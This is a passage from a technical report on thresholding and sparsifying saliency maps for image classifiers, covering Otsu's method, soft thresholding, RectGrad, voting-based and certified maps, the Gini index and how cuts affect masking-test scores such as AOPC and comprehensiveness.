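Ranked by lowest error, learned masks come first of the four methods with the first rule, second with the second and third with the third. The best settings also differ widely. For plain gradients, the best share of the total was only 10%, probably because much of the score in gradient maps is scattered across the background. Comparing all methods with one rule and one setting therefore favours those whose scores suit that choice.

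### Otsu's method

Otsu's method tries every possible cutoff and picks the one that best separates the scores into two groups. Nobuyuki Otsu published it in 1979 for separating objects from backgrounds in images.

Suppose a share ω₀ of the scores falls below the cutoff, with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², and a share ω₁ falls above it, with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁². The variance of all the scores splits into a part within the groups and a part between them:

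$$\sigma^2 = \underbrace{\omega_0\sigma_0^2+\omega_1\sigma_1^2}_{\text{within}} + \underbrace{\omega_0(\mu_0-\mu)^2+\omega_1(\mu_1-\mu)^2}_{\text{between}}.$$

The overall mean is μ = ω₀μ₀ + ω₁μ₁, so μ₀ − μ = ω₁(μ₀ − μ₁) and μ₁ − μ = ω₀(μ₁ − μ₀). Substituting these into the second part, and using ω₀ + ω₁ = 1, gives

$$\sigma_b^2 = \omega_0\omega_1(\mu_0-\mu_1)^2.$$

The total variance does not depend on the cutoff, so maximising the variance between the groups also minimises the variance within them. In the six-region example, separating A and B from the rest gives group means of 0.40 and 0, so the between-group variance is (1/3)(2/3)(0.40)² = 0.036. The next best split, which also keeps C, gives 0.028.

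Otsu's method assumes only that two distinct classes exist, according to *Fast OTSU Thresholding Using Bisection Method* (2025). *The role of visual saliency in the automation of seismic interpretation* (2018) applies it to maps of visually striking structures in seismic images and explicitly assumes that the scores have two peaks. But the method still returns a cutoff when there is only one peak, and two clear peaks do not guarantee a good cutoff. *A Generalization of Otsu's Method and Minimum Error Thresholding* (2020) shows that if the two groups differ greatly in size, the method can split the larger group instead of separating the two.

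Otsu's method can keep too much of a saliency map when the important area is small. Suppose 3% of the pixels score between 0.9 and 1.0, and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. A cutoff between 0.5 and 0.9 gives a between-group variance of 0.014, but a cutoff near 0.29 gives 0.020. Otsu's method maximizes this variance, so it chooses the lower cutoff and keeps about 44% of the image. This happens because the variance includes the factor ω₀ω₁, the product of the two groups' shares of the pixels, which is largest when the groups are equal in size.

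These methods also ignore where the pixels are, so shuffling a map's pixels leaves the cutoff unchanged. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) argues that automatic thresholds understate how well a method can localise objects because they ignore context within the image.

### Inputs known to be irrelevant

If a researcher knows that a set B of inputs has no influence on the class, their scores can supply the cutoff:

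$$\text{keep } i \text{ if } s_i > \max_{j\in B}s_j.$$

Schwenke and Atzmueller used this rule with the irrelevant inputs in ANDOR. The number of kept inputs can vary from sample to sample, but the rule assumes that the irrelevant inputs show how high unimportant inputs can score. One spuriously high score in B can cause the rule to remove inputs that the model needed, and the cutoff tends to rise as B grows. Real data also rarely include inputs that are certain to be irrelevant.

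None of the other rules can detect a map that contains only noise. The table gives the approximate share of a 224 by 224 map that each rule keeps when all scores are random and independent. The scores follow either a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 or an exponential distribution, which has many low scores and a few high ones.

| Rule | Uniform noise | Exponential noise |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 5% | 5% |
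| 20% of the maximum | 80% | 10% |
| Mean | 50% | 37% |
| Twice the mean | 0% | 14% |
| 80% of the total | 55% | 44% |
| Otsu's method | 50% | 20% |
| Highest of three irrelevant inputs | 25% | 25% |

The last row applies to the parts outside B. Each has a one-in-four chance of outscoring all three irrelevant inputs, whatever the distribution. If the cutoff is a fraction of the maximum score, the share of the map it keeps also depends on the number of pixels. The largest of n exponential scores averages about (ln n + 0.58) times the mean, so the cutoff rises with the size of the map. A cutoff at 20% of the maximum keeps about 31% of an exponential noise map of 14 by 14 cells, but only 10% of one with 224 by 224 pixels.

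### One cutoff per input or one for the dataset

All these rules can set a separate cutoff for each input using only the scores in its own map, so the map's overall scale doesn't affect which regions they keep. Suppose a second image has the same six scores as the first, each divided by ten. Every rule in the first table keeps the same regions in both images. A single cutoff of 0.10 for the whole dataset would keep A, B and C in the first image and nothing in the second.

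Which result is better depends on why the second map is weak. If both maps come from Integrated Gradients with the same baseline, the scores in the second add up to an output change of only 0.08, and an empty kept set is correct because there is little to explain. But if the scores are plain gradients, they may be small because the output has levelled off, even though the model relied heavily on the scored regions. A dataset-wide cutoff on raw scores therefore assumes that a score of 0.10 means the same in every input. Schwenke and Atzmueller make this assumption when they pool scores across samples, but they suspect it holds only partly because their earlier results varied widely.

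Many researchers first normalise each map and then cut every map at the same fraction of its maximum. Choe and colleagues normalise because score statistics "differ vastly across images". The raw scores then don't need to be comparable, but a given fraction of the maximum must mean the same thing in every image. This did not hold for the radar images. A cutoff of 45% worked well on one image, where 30% let in too much background and higher values cut off part of the object, but other images needed different fractions. Choe and colleagues add that the best cutoff depends heavily on the data and the model's architecture.

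A percentile can also apply to the whole dataset. If a researcher pools the scores from all images and keeps the top 5%, some images may keep half their pixels and others none. *Feature Accentuation* proposes shared scaling for a similar purpose, so that a feature can show up across an entire image or not at all. Both methods require scores that are comparable between images.

Schwenke and Atzmueller also tried cutoffs at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 times each sample's mean, which let the number of kept inputs vary without requiring a dataset-wide scale. The same kind of cutoff also appears in global surrogates, which pool many maps.

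### The order of the steps

Smoothing a map before a cut gives a different kept set from smoothing it afterwards. Take a row of eight pixels and replace each score with the average of itself and its two neighbours, treating anything beyond the ends as zero:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Smoothed | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

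A cut at half the maximum keeps pixels 2, 5, 6 and 7 of the original row. After smoothing, the same rule keeps only pixels 5, 6 and 7, because smoothing spreads out the isolated peak at pixel 2. Smoothing after the cut leaves all eight pixels with scores above zero. Smoothing first improves the map if pixel 2 was noise, but removes real evidence if the model relied on it.

*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* blurs its learned masks before cutting them, to test whether they still have their effect on the model without the fine detail. *ELF* (2019), which uses saliency maps to find distinctive points in images, blurs each map before computing an automatic cutoff. The brain-scan researchers also smoothed first. Their rescaling step did not change which voxels the later percentile cut kept, because it preserved the order of the voxels' values.

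Enlarging a coarse map raises the same issue. For example, if two neighbouring cells of equal width score 1 and 0, a cut at either 30% or 70% of the maximum keeps the first cell, which is half the area. Linear interpolation before the cut makes the scores fall steadily from 1 at the centre of the first cell to 0 at the centre of the second. A 30% cut then keeps 60% of the area, and a 70% cut keeps 40%. When a 14 by 14 map is enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, this moves the edge of the kept area about three pixels outward for the 30% cut and inward for the 70% cut.

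### Soft masks

A hard threshold treats two nearly equal scores in opposite ways if they fall on either side of the cutoff. A soft mask instead gives each part a weight between 0 and 1, usually with a sigmoid function:

$$m_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(s_i-c)}}.$$

The weight is one half at the centre c and changes more sharply around c as the factor γ grows, so the mask approaches a hard cut there. Dividing the six scores by their maximum and setting c = 0.2 and γ = 5 gives weights of 0.98 for A, 0.88 for B, 0.50 for C, 0.38 for D and E, and 0.05 for F. With γ = 50, D and E fall below 0.01, but C stays at 0.50.

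Soft masks are useful for training because their slope, γm(1 − m), is never zero. A hard cut has zero slope everywhere except at the cutoff, where the slope is undefined, so it provides no usable gradient for improving the scores. In *Learning Propagation Rules for Attribution Map Generation*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2020) used soft masks to learn how gradients should pass back through a network's non-linear layers. They scaled each map to the range from 0 to 1 and made two masks, one to suppress high-scoring pixels and the other to suppress low-scoring pixels. They then adjusted the backward pass so that the first mask lowered the model's score for the class and the second raised it, with a penalty for masking too much.

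The centre of a soft mask relies on the same assumption as a hard cutoff. Yang and colleagues added their mask step because the distribution of scores varies widely between maps. But they kept the centres fixed after scaling, so one extreme score can still push the others below the centre. Multiplying an image by a soft mask also dims pixels instead of removing them. With γ = 5, regions D and E would keep 38% of their brightness, and a network might still recognise what they contain.

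## Sparsifying while the map is computed

Thresholding a finished map uses only the scores the attribution method has already produced. Other methods make the map sparse while computing it. Some add a penalty on the scores, some block weak signals inside the network, and some threshold many noisy maps before averaging them. These methods can reorder the parts as well as remove the lowest-scoring ones, so the result can be better or worse than any thresholded version of the original map.

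### Soft thresholding

The simplest approach replaces the original scores s with new scores z that stay close to them but have a smaller total size. The new scores minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[\tfrac{1}{2}(z_i - s_i)^2 + \lambda |z_i|\Big].$$

The first term is a least-squares fit, and the second, the L1 penalty, adds a cost of λ for each unit of absolute score. No term involves more than one score, so each score has its own solution. For a positive z, the derivative is z − s + λ, which is zero at z = s − λ. This value is positive only if s is greater than λ. For a negative z, the same steps give z = s + λ, which requires s to be below −λ. If s lies between −λ and λ, the minimum is at z = 0. Together, the three cases give

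$$z_i = \text{sign}(s_i)\,\max(|s_i| - \lambda,\ 0).$$

This operation is soft thresholding. It removes every score whose size is at most λ and moves all the others towards zero by λ. A soft mask, in contrast, gives every part a weight above zero. With λ = 0.15, the six-region example becomes:

| Map | A | B | C | D and E | F | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
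| Hard cut at 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Soft threshold at 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.45 |

The hard-cut scores add up to the model's output on A, B and F alone, but the soft-thresholded scores do not. Soft thresholding also lowers B's score from 60% of A's to 43%. The order stays the same, so a test that depends only on rank gives both maps the same result. But an additive surrogate that uses the soft-thresholded scores underestimates the effect of every region it includes.

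The shrinkage comes from the L1 penalty. If the penalty is instead a fixed λ for each nonzero score, whatever its size, then keeping a score s unchanged adds λ to the objective and setting it to zero adds s²/2. The objective is therefore lowest when every score with |s| > √(2λ) is left unchanged and the rest are set to zero, which is a hard cut. A limit on the number of nonzero scores, known as an L0 constraint, also leads to a hard cut.

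*SSplain* (Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025) compares L0 and L1 constraints on masks that explain a classifier for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature infants. The method searches for a mask that preserves the correct diagnosis when multiplied with an image of the retina's blood vessels. The mask's values lie between 0 and 1, and a penalty keeps neighbouring values similar. Over 50 rounds, the method alternates between fitting the mask to the classifier and enforcing the constraint. The L0 version keeps the highest values, up to half the number of vessel pixels, and sets the rest to zero, while the L1 version limits the sum of the values. Repeating the cuts lets the method refit the remaining values after removing others, which a single cut at the end would not allow.

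On 100 test images, the L0 version matched or beat the L1 version in every comparison. Both versions beat nine other methods in insertion and deletion tests, but part of that advantage came from how they were designed. Their masks could cover only vessels, while most of the other methods also scored the black background. They also minimise the classifier's error on a masked image, which is close to what an insertion test measures. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the L0 version again did best on insertion, but two simpler methods did better on deletion.

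MoreauGrad, which Zhang and Farnia proposed in 2023, also has a sparse version. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, describe it as a saliency map that comes from an optimisation problem with a sparsity penalty. The name refers to the Moreau envelope, a standard way to smooth a function. For a class score f and an image x, the envelope is the lowest value of

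$$f(x+\delta) + \frac{1}{2\rho}\|\delta\|_2^2$$

over all changes δ to the image, where ρ controls how far the search reaches. If δ* is the best change, the gradient of the envelope is −δ*/ρ, which can serve as a saliency map.

Adding an L1 penalty λ‖δ‖₁ to a problem of this kind shows how sparsity can arise. Where f is nearly linear with gradient g, each pixel contributes gδ + δ²/(2ρ) + λ|δ|. Minimising this as before gives

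$$-\frac{\delta^*}{\rho} = \text{sign}(g)\,\max(|g| - \lambda,\ 0),$$

which is the soft-thresholded gradient. Where f curves, the solution also depends on the model's behaviour at some distance from x, so the map can differ from any cut of the plain gradient.

### Thresholds inside the network

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, replaced the top-left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with random values. The corner contained no information about the class, and the trained network's accuracy hardly changed, yet its gradient maps still gave the corner nonzero scores. The researchers concluded that networks pass irrelevant features forward from layer to layer and that the backward pass accumulates the resulting noise. Their method, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, removes weak signals at every layer.

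Each hidden unit i in their networks has an activation a, which is zero or positive, and receives a gradient R from the layer above. The ordinary backward pass sends R on if a is positive. RectGrad has a stricter condition:

$$R_i^{(l)} = \begin{cases} R_i^{(l+1)} & \text{if } a_i^{(l)} R_i^{(l+1)} > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The product aR approximates the unit's contribution to the output, and τ is a chosen percentile of these products within the layer. Kim and colleagues illustrate why they use the product with four units that have activations of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and gradients of 1, 10, −100 and 1,000, giving products of 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only one unit may pass, the rule selects the second, which raises the output most. Selecting by activation would pick the first unit, by gradient the inactive fourth, and by absolute product the third, which lowers the output.

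RectGrad applies a separate threshold when the backward pass reaches the image, multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient and setting negative products to zero. To check whether this step explained the cleaner maps, the researchers also displayed maps without it. They also cut the competing methods' maps at the 95th percentile so that all the maps had similar sparsity. RectGrad's maps still had less background noise. A final cut cannot reproduce this effect if noise has given a background pixel a higher score than an object pixel.

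Kim and colleagues also retrained networks on images with some pixels replaced. When they replaced the pixels that each method ranked lowest, average accuracy (higher is better) was 0.662 for RectGrad, 0.607 for the next best method and 0.556 for a random ranking. When they replaced the highest-ranked pixels, average accuracy (lower is better) was 0.539 for RectGrad, 0.541 for gradient times input and 0.556 for a random ranking. RectGrad's main advantage was therefore in finding pixels that contributed little to the networks' accuracy.

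Removing weak units can also discard real evidence. Suppose the output is the sum of nine hidden units. Pixel P drives one unit to an activation of 5, and pixel Q drives each of the other eight to an activation of 1. Q contributes 8 to the output and P contributes 5, and the ordinary gradient multiplied by the input correctly ranks Q higher. With τ between 1 and 5, RectGrad removes all eight of Q's units and gives Q a score of zero.

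The percentile also matters. Kim and colleagues saw little change in the maps between the 20th and 80th percentiles, probably because most activations were zero and τ therefore stayed near zero. At τ = 0, RectGrad is the same as Guided Backpropagation multiplied by the input, apart from the final cut. Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation's maps did not change when they randomised the network's weights. Kim and colleagues argue that higher thresholds avoid this problem. At the 98th percentile, their maps often changed when a small adversarial change to the image altered the predicted class, but they show this only with example images and do not measure it.

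### Voting over noisy copies

Sparsified SmoothGrad (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) modifies SmoothGrad by thresholding each noisy copy's map before averaging. In its simplest form, it sets every pixel above the cutoff in each map to 1 and the rest to 0.

Suppose pixel P scores 20 in one of ten copies and 0 in the others, while pixel Q scores 1.5 in all ten.

| Calculation | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
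| Plain average | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Average after a cut at 1, kept scores unchanged | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Share of votes with a cutoff of 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Average of the squared scores | 40 | 2.25 |

Plain averaging ranks P first, while voting ranks Q first. The order reverses only when each kept score is replaced by 1. The cut alone does not reverse it, as the second row shows. Squaring, as in SmoothGrad-squared, widens P's lead.

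Voting improves the map if P's single high score is a chance effect of the noise. But if the model is very sensitive to P in some images close to the original, voting hides most of that sensitivity. The ranking also depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 2, Q gets no votes and P ranks first again.

### Certified maps

Voting limits how far a small change to the image can move the result, because each vote can only be 0 or 1. Suppose such a change raises the chance of P's high score from 10% to 11%. P's expected share of votes rises by 0.01, whatever the size of the score. Its expected average score rises by 0.2 if the high score is 20, but by 200 if it is 20,000.

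This limit allows a mathematical guarantee. Let p be the probability that a pixel gets a vote when the image has random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the image itself then changes by δ, the new probability is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If p is above a threshold τ greater than one half, the pixel keeps a majority of the votes for every change smaller than

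$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) report in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* that Levine and colleagues used this technique, randomised smoothing, to certify a minimum overlap between the top-scoring pixels before and after a change to the image. The method of Anani, Lorenz and colleagues certifies individual pixels. It computes maps for 100 noisy copies of the image and marks the top K% of pixels in each map with 1 and the rest with 0. It certifies a pixel as important if the probability of a 1 exceeds τ, and as unimportant if the probability of a 0 exceeds τ. Otherwise it leaves the pixel uncertified.

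With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, the radius R is 0.10. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 image, this is a change of about 0.00026 per value. If the values run from 0 to 1, that is less than a tenth of one brightness level out of 256. A higher τ gives a larger radius but requires more copies. At τ = 0.95, the share of certified pixels fell to zero for every method. Even 100 unanimous votes could not certify a pixel at this threshold, because a pixel with a true vote share of 0.95 would win all 100 votes 0.6% of the time, and the researchers allowed an error rate of only 0.1%.

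The experiments covered 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet models, using 100 images. For maps computed at the input, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels, followed by LRP. RISE averages the model's output over thousands of random masks. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and the product of gradient and input had almost no certified pixels. Certification rates were higher for the coarser maps from the networks' final layers.

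The certificate covers the map's stability, not its faithfulness. A method that always marked the same central square would have every pixel certified without using the model. Random maps can also be certified. If K is 5% and every copy produces an unrelated random map, each pixel falls outside the top 5% with a probability of 0.95. With enough copies, all the pixels would be certified as unimportant at τ = 0.75.

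Anani and colleagues found a similar failure in practice. At the final layer of the convolutional networks, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation had the highest certification rates, but their maps were almost constant grid-like patterns. When the researchers joined four images into one and counted how many certified important pixels fell in the correct quarter, these two methods did no better than chance. LRP, RISE and occlusion, which covers one area of the image at a time, were nearly perfect when K was 10%.

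Anani and colleagues also deleted certified pixels and tracked the model's confidence. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation again caused steep drops in confidence at the final layer, although neither method had located the right image. The researchers suggest that deleting pixels in a grid pattern itself disrupted the predictions.

### The Gini index

Researchers who want sparse maps need a way to measure sparsity, and many use the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Suwal, Bhusal and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, define it for a map with d parts as

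$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{|s|_{(k)}}{\|s\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d},$$

where |s|₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest absolute score and ‖s‖₁ is the sum of all the absolute scores. If all scores are equal, G is 0. If a single part has the entire score, G is 1 − 1/d, which is close to 1 for a large image.

Cutting the smallest scores always raises this index if the cut removes some nonzero scores and keeps others. The first fraction is a part's share of the total, and the second is largest for the smallest scores. The sum is therefore an average of the second fraction, weighted by the shares. A cut removes the shares for which the second fraction is largest and increases the remaining shares, since they must again add up to 1. This lowers the average, so G rises.

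| Version of the six-region map | Gini index |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.43 |
| Hard cut, keeping A, B and F | 0.60 |
| Soft threshold at 0.15, keeping the same three regions | 0.68 |
| Hard cut, keeping A and B | 0.71 |
| Hard cut, keeping A | 0.83 |

The original map is the only correct one in the table, yet it has the lowest index. Even for a large map of random scores between 0 and 1, keeping only the top 5% raises the Gini index from 0.33 to 0.95.

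### Training a model to have sparse gradients

Gong and colleagues measured what sparsification costs. They removed pixels from the most relevant to the least relevant and averaged the resulting drop in the model's output. They call this measure fidelity, but in the terms used here it is a test of faithfulness. In one illustrated example, sparsifying a plain gradient map lowered the score by more than 82%. The average losses were smaller:

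| Method | Loss after 20 steps (%) | 50 steps (%) | 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsified plain gradients | 2.75 | 18.93 | 36.16 |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad | 25.34 | 24.84 | 18.13 |
| Sparse MoreauGrad | 11.29 | 32.32 | 45.61 |

The first row compares sparsified gradients with the original gradients, while the other two rows use SmoothGrad as the reference. The figures for MoreauGrad therefore reflect both sparsity and any other difference between MoreauGrad and SmoothGrad. In the first row, the loss starts small and grows as the test continues. One likely reason is that sparsifying preserves the order of the top pixels but sets all the others to zero, so the later steps have no ranking to follow.

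The researchers' alternative is adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs with small changes that raise its loss L. As with the adversarial replacements in Hsieh and colleagues' masking test, changing one value by a small amount ε can raise the loss by about ε|gᵢ|, where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that value. If every value may change by up to ε, the worst change therefore adds about

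$$\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|.$$

Training against such changes is thus roughly the same as training on the ordinary loss plus an L1 penalty on the gradient. Soft thresholding applies this penalty to a map after training, whereas adversarial training applies it while the network's weights are being learned. Adding the penalty directly to the loss instead of training adversarially did not give the maps the desired structure.

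They tested the approach on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. They also removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels from the training images and retrained a network on each version. The last column gives the difference in accuracy between the two versions. A larger difference indicates that the map better separated informative pixels from uninformative ones.

| Training | Gini index (%) | Accuracy (%) | Retraining gap (points) |
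|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.53 | 89.04 | 1.81 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.01 | 56.73 | 90.46 | 2.95 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.05 | 62.04 | 84.13 | 2.12 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.10 | 65.53 | 78.85 | 1.97 |

The mildest setting improved all three measures. Stronger settings made the maps even sparser, but the retraining gap narrowed and accuracy fell by up to ten points. Accuracy drops that large are hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of them as minor.

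Gong and colleagues say their approach loses no faithfulness because it still uses the plain gradient. This is true by definition, since they measure faithfulness loss against the plain gradient of the same network. But adversarial training produces a different network, so its map cannot explain the original network's predictions. A hospital that wants to know why its existing classifier flagged a scan would learn only how a retrained classifier might have classified it.

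In another experiment, they used a related penalty to train a bird classifier to have larger gradients where experts had looked. The overlap between the top 5% of the saliency map and the experts' gaze rose from 33% to 51%, and accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. The maps looked more like human attention because the researchers had changed the model rather than found a better way to explain the original.

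### Sparsity and faithfulness compared

Pruning, which removes a network's smallest weights, also changes the model. Suwal and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, in several rounds. After each round, they reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained the network. Accuracy on ImageNette was 84.2% before pruning and stayed between 83.1% and 85.6% with up to 70% of the weights removed.

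The pruning levels that gave the sparsest maps did not give the most faithful ones. For plain gradients, the Gini index peaked at about 10% pruning, while faithfulness in a masking test peaked at 20%. For Integrated Gradients, the Gini index peaked at about 20%, where faithfulness had hardly changed, and faithfulness peaked at 50–70%, where the maps looked noisier. However, because each pruning level gives a different network, a steeper loss of accuracy under masking may mean that the network tolerates missing pixels less well rather than that its map is better.

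Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, avoided this problem by comparing four map methods on the same networks and images. They measured sparsity as

$$1 - \frac{\|a\|_1}{\sqrt{n}\,\|a\|_2},$$

which is 0 for a map a with n equal scores and approaches 1 when a single score dominates. For faithfulness, they masked the highest-ranked patches and averaged the drop in the class probability, so a higher result is better.

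Eigen-CAM had the sparsest maps in every configuration they tested, but the lowest average faithfulness over 12 combinations of network and dataset. It averaged 0.582, against 0.614 for Grad-CAM, 0.604 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.600 for the researchers' own method. Sparsity may not be the cause, because Eigen-CAM builds its map from the main pattern of variation in the network's features and ignores the class score. An exception was a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where Eigen-CAM was both the sparsest method (0.617, against 0.258 for Grad-CAM) and the most faithful (0.647, against 0.629).

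## How a cut changes the results of masking tests

Some masking tests use the full ranking of saliency scores, and others use only the features kept after the cut. A cut barely affects the first steps of a ranking-based test, but it can determine the result of a test on the kept features.

Let f be the model's output for the class in question and x⁽ʲ⁾ the input after j masking steps. Deletion is a most-relevant-first (MoRF) test because it hides the highest-scoring parts first. A least-relevant-first (LeRF) test hides the lowest-scoring parts first, so a good map keeps f(x⁽ʲ⁾) high for as long as possible. If all the tests fill hidden parts with the same values, the insertion curve is the LeRF curve read backwards, because restoring the top j parts of a fully masked input gives the same result as hiding all the other parts of the original.

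Researchers often condense a MoRF curve into the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in output over the first L steps:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{j=0}^{L}\big[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(j)})\big].$$

The six-region example gives these curves:

| Regions hidden | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
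| LeRF | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The MoRF curve rises at the last step because hiding F removes a negative contribution. Its AOPC over all six steps is 0.707.

### Rescaling leaves the curve alone, and a cut creates ties

Rescaling the scores with a strictly increasing function g does not change the order of the parts, because g(sᵢ) is greater than g(sⱼ) exactly when sᵢ is greater than sⱼ. Parts that tied still tie. If the test breaks ties by the same rule, it hides the same parts at every step, so the model receives the same inputs and the curve stays the same. Doubling the scores, dividing them by their maximum, or shifting the lowest to 0 therefore has no effect on the result.

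The proof assumes that the test hides the same units that the researcher rescaled. Many tests instead hide patches and score each patch by the mean of its pixel scores. A patch with pixel scores of 1 and 9 has a mean of 5, so it ranks below a patch with two scores of 6. Squaring the pixel scores reverses the order, because the means become 41 and 36.

Now suppose the researcher keeps the k highest scores, all of them positive, and sets the others to zero. The kept parts stay in the same order and above all the rest, so the first k steps of the MoRF curve are identical. After that, the remaining parts all score zero and the result depends on how the software breaks ties. Keeping only A and B gives:

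| Map and order of the tied regions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.707 |
| Cut, then C, D, E, F | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.707 |
| Cut, then random order (average) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.643 |
| Cut, then F, E, D, C | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.579 |

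So the same cut map can appear to lose 0%, 9% or 18% of its faithfulness. If the test stops after two steps, the AOPC is 0.433 in every row.

A stable sorting routine leaves tied pixels in their storage order. After hiding the kept pixels, the test may therefore hide the rest of the image row by row, which can affect a network differently from hiding scattered pixels. If the cut also sets the kept scores to 1, the kept pixels tie with one another too. Only the start of the curve, the point where all the kept pixels have just been hidden, and the end are then the same however ties are broken.

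Ties affect LeRF from the first step because it hides the pixels with zero scores first. If a cut sets the scores of 80% of the pixels to zero and the test hides only the lowest-scoring half, the entire result depends on tie-breaking.

A pure hard cut cannot reduce measured faithfulness within the first k steps of MoRF. If a sparsified map loses faithfulness there, the method also reordered the top parts, or the kept set ran out sooner on some inputs than on others. After step k, the original map still ranks the remaining parts, but the cut map does not. The growing losses that Gong and colleagues measured for sparsified gradients fit this pattern.

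The later loss matters to someone who needs a full ranking of the pixels, because the cut discards part of that ranking. For someone who only wants the top 5% of pixels, a fair comparison stops both curves at k, since the remaining pixels are never used.

### Why larger kept sets score better

ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text models, introduced two measures that compare the model's output on the full input with its output on part of it. For a kept set R, they are

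$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R).$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because hiding the kept set should hurt the prediction. Sufficiency should be low, because the kept set alone should preserve the prediction. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, count label changes instead. They define sufficiency as the share of cases in which the kept words alone give the same label, so a higher value is better.

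| Kept set | Output on kept set | Output on the rest | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A, B | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| A, B, C | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| A to E | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| All six | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Keeping the whole input gives the same two results as choosing A and B, although it does not single out any region. More generally, f(R) equals f(x) when R is the whole input, so a map of ones always has a sufficiency of zero. Adding any region with a positive score improves both measures. In an additive model whose empty input gives 0, the two measures sum to f(x), so either can be calculated from the other.

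Graph researchers use accuracy-based versions of masking tests called Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, which measure what this report calls faithfulness. Fidelity+ is the loss of accuracy after removing the kept set, and Fidelity− is the loss after removing everything else. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a characterization score, the weighted harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−, which is used because a low Fidelity− is good. The score still does not penalise large explanations. If removing every edge lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 10%, an explanation that keeps every edge has a Fidelity+ of 0.8, a Fidelity− of 0 and, with equal weights, a combined score of 0.89.

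One response is to report the explanation's size separately from its sufficiency. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines sparsity as the average share of features outside the kept set. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explanations, uses the entropy of the normalised scores, which also works for maps without a cut. With a separate size measure, readers can spot a map of ones, which keeps every feature, but they must still decide how much sufficiency to give up for a smaller set.

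The other response is to keep the same number of features for every method. In *DANCE*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2021) kept the top 20% of features from each map, set them to 1 and measured the class probability on what remained. They pointed out that a map of ones would otherwise get the best score. They also rejected rescaling each map to between 0 and 1 and multiplying it by the image, because this would favour maps with high scores everywhere.

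Explanations cut to their top k items can contain different numbers of words. Sun and colleagues compared explanations made of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases, so the top item contained one word, two words or more. For each input, they counted the distinct words in the top k phrase pairs, then took enough items from the other explanations to reach the same number of words. At matched sizes, single words did better on comprehensiveness and phrase pairs did better on sufficiency.

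A drawback of matching is that masking tests can no longer measure whether a method distinguishes small important areas from large ones.

### How the cutting rule can reverse a ranking

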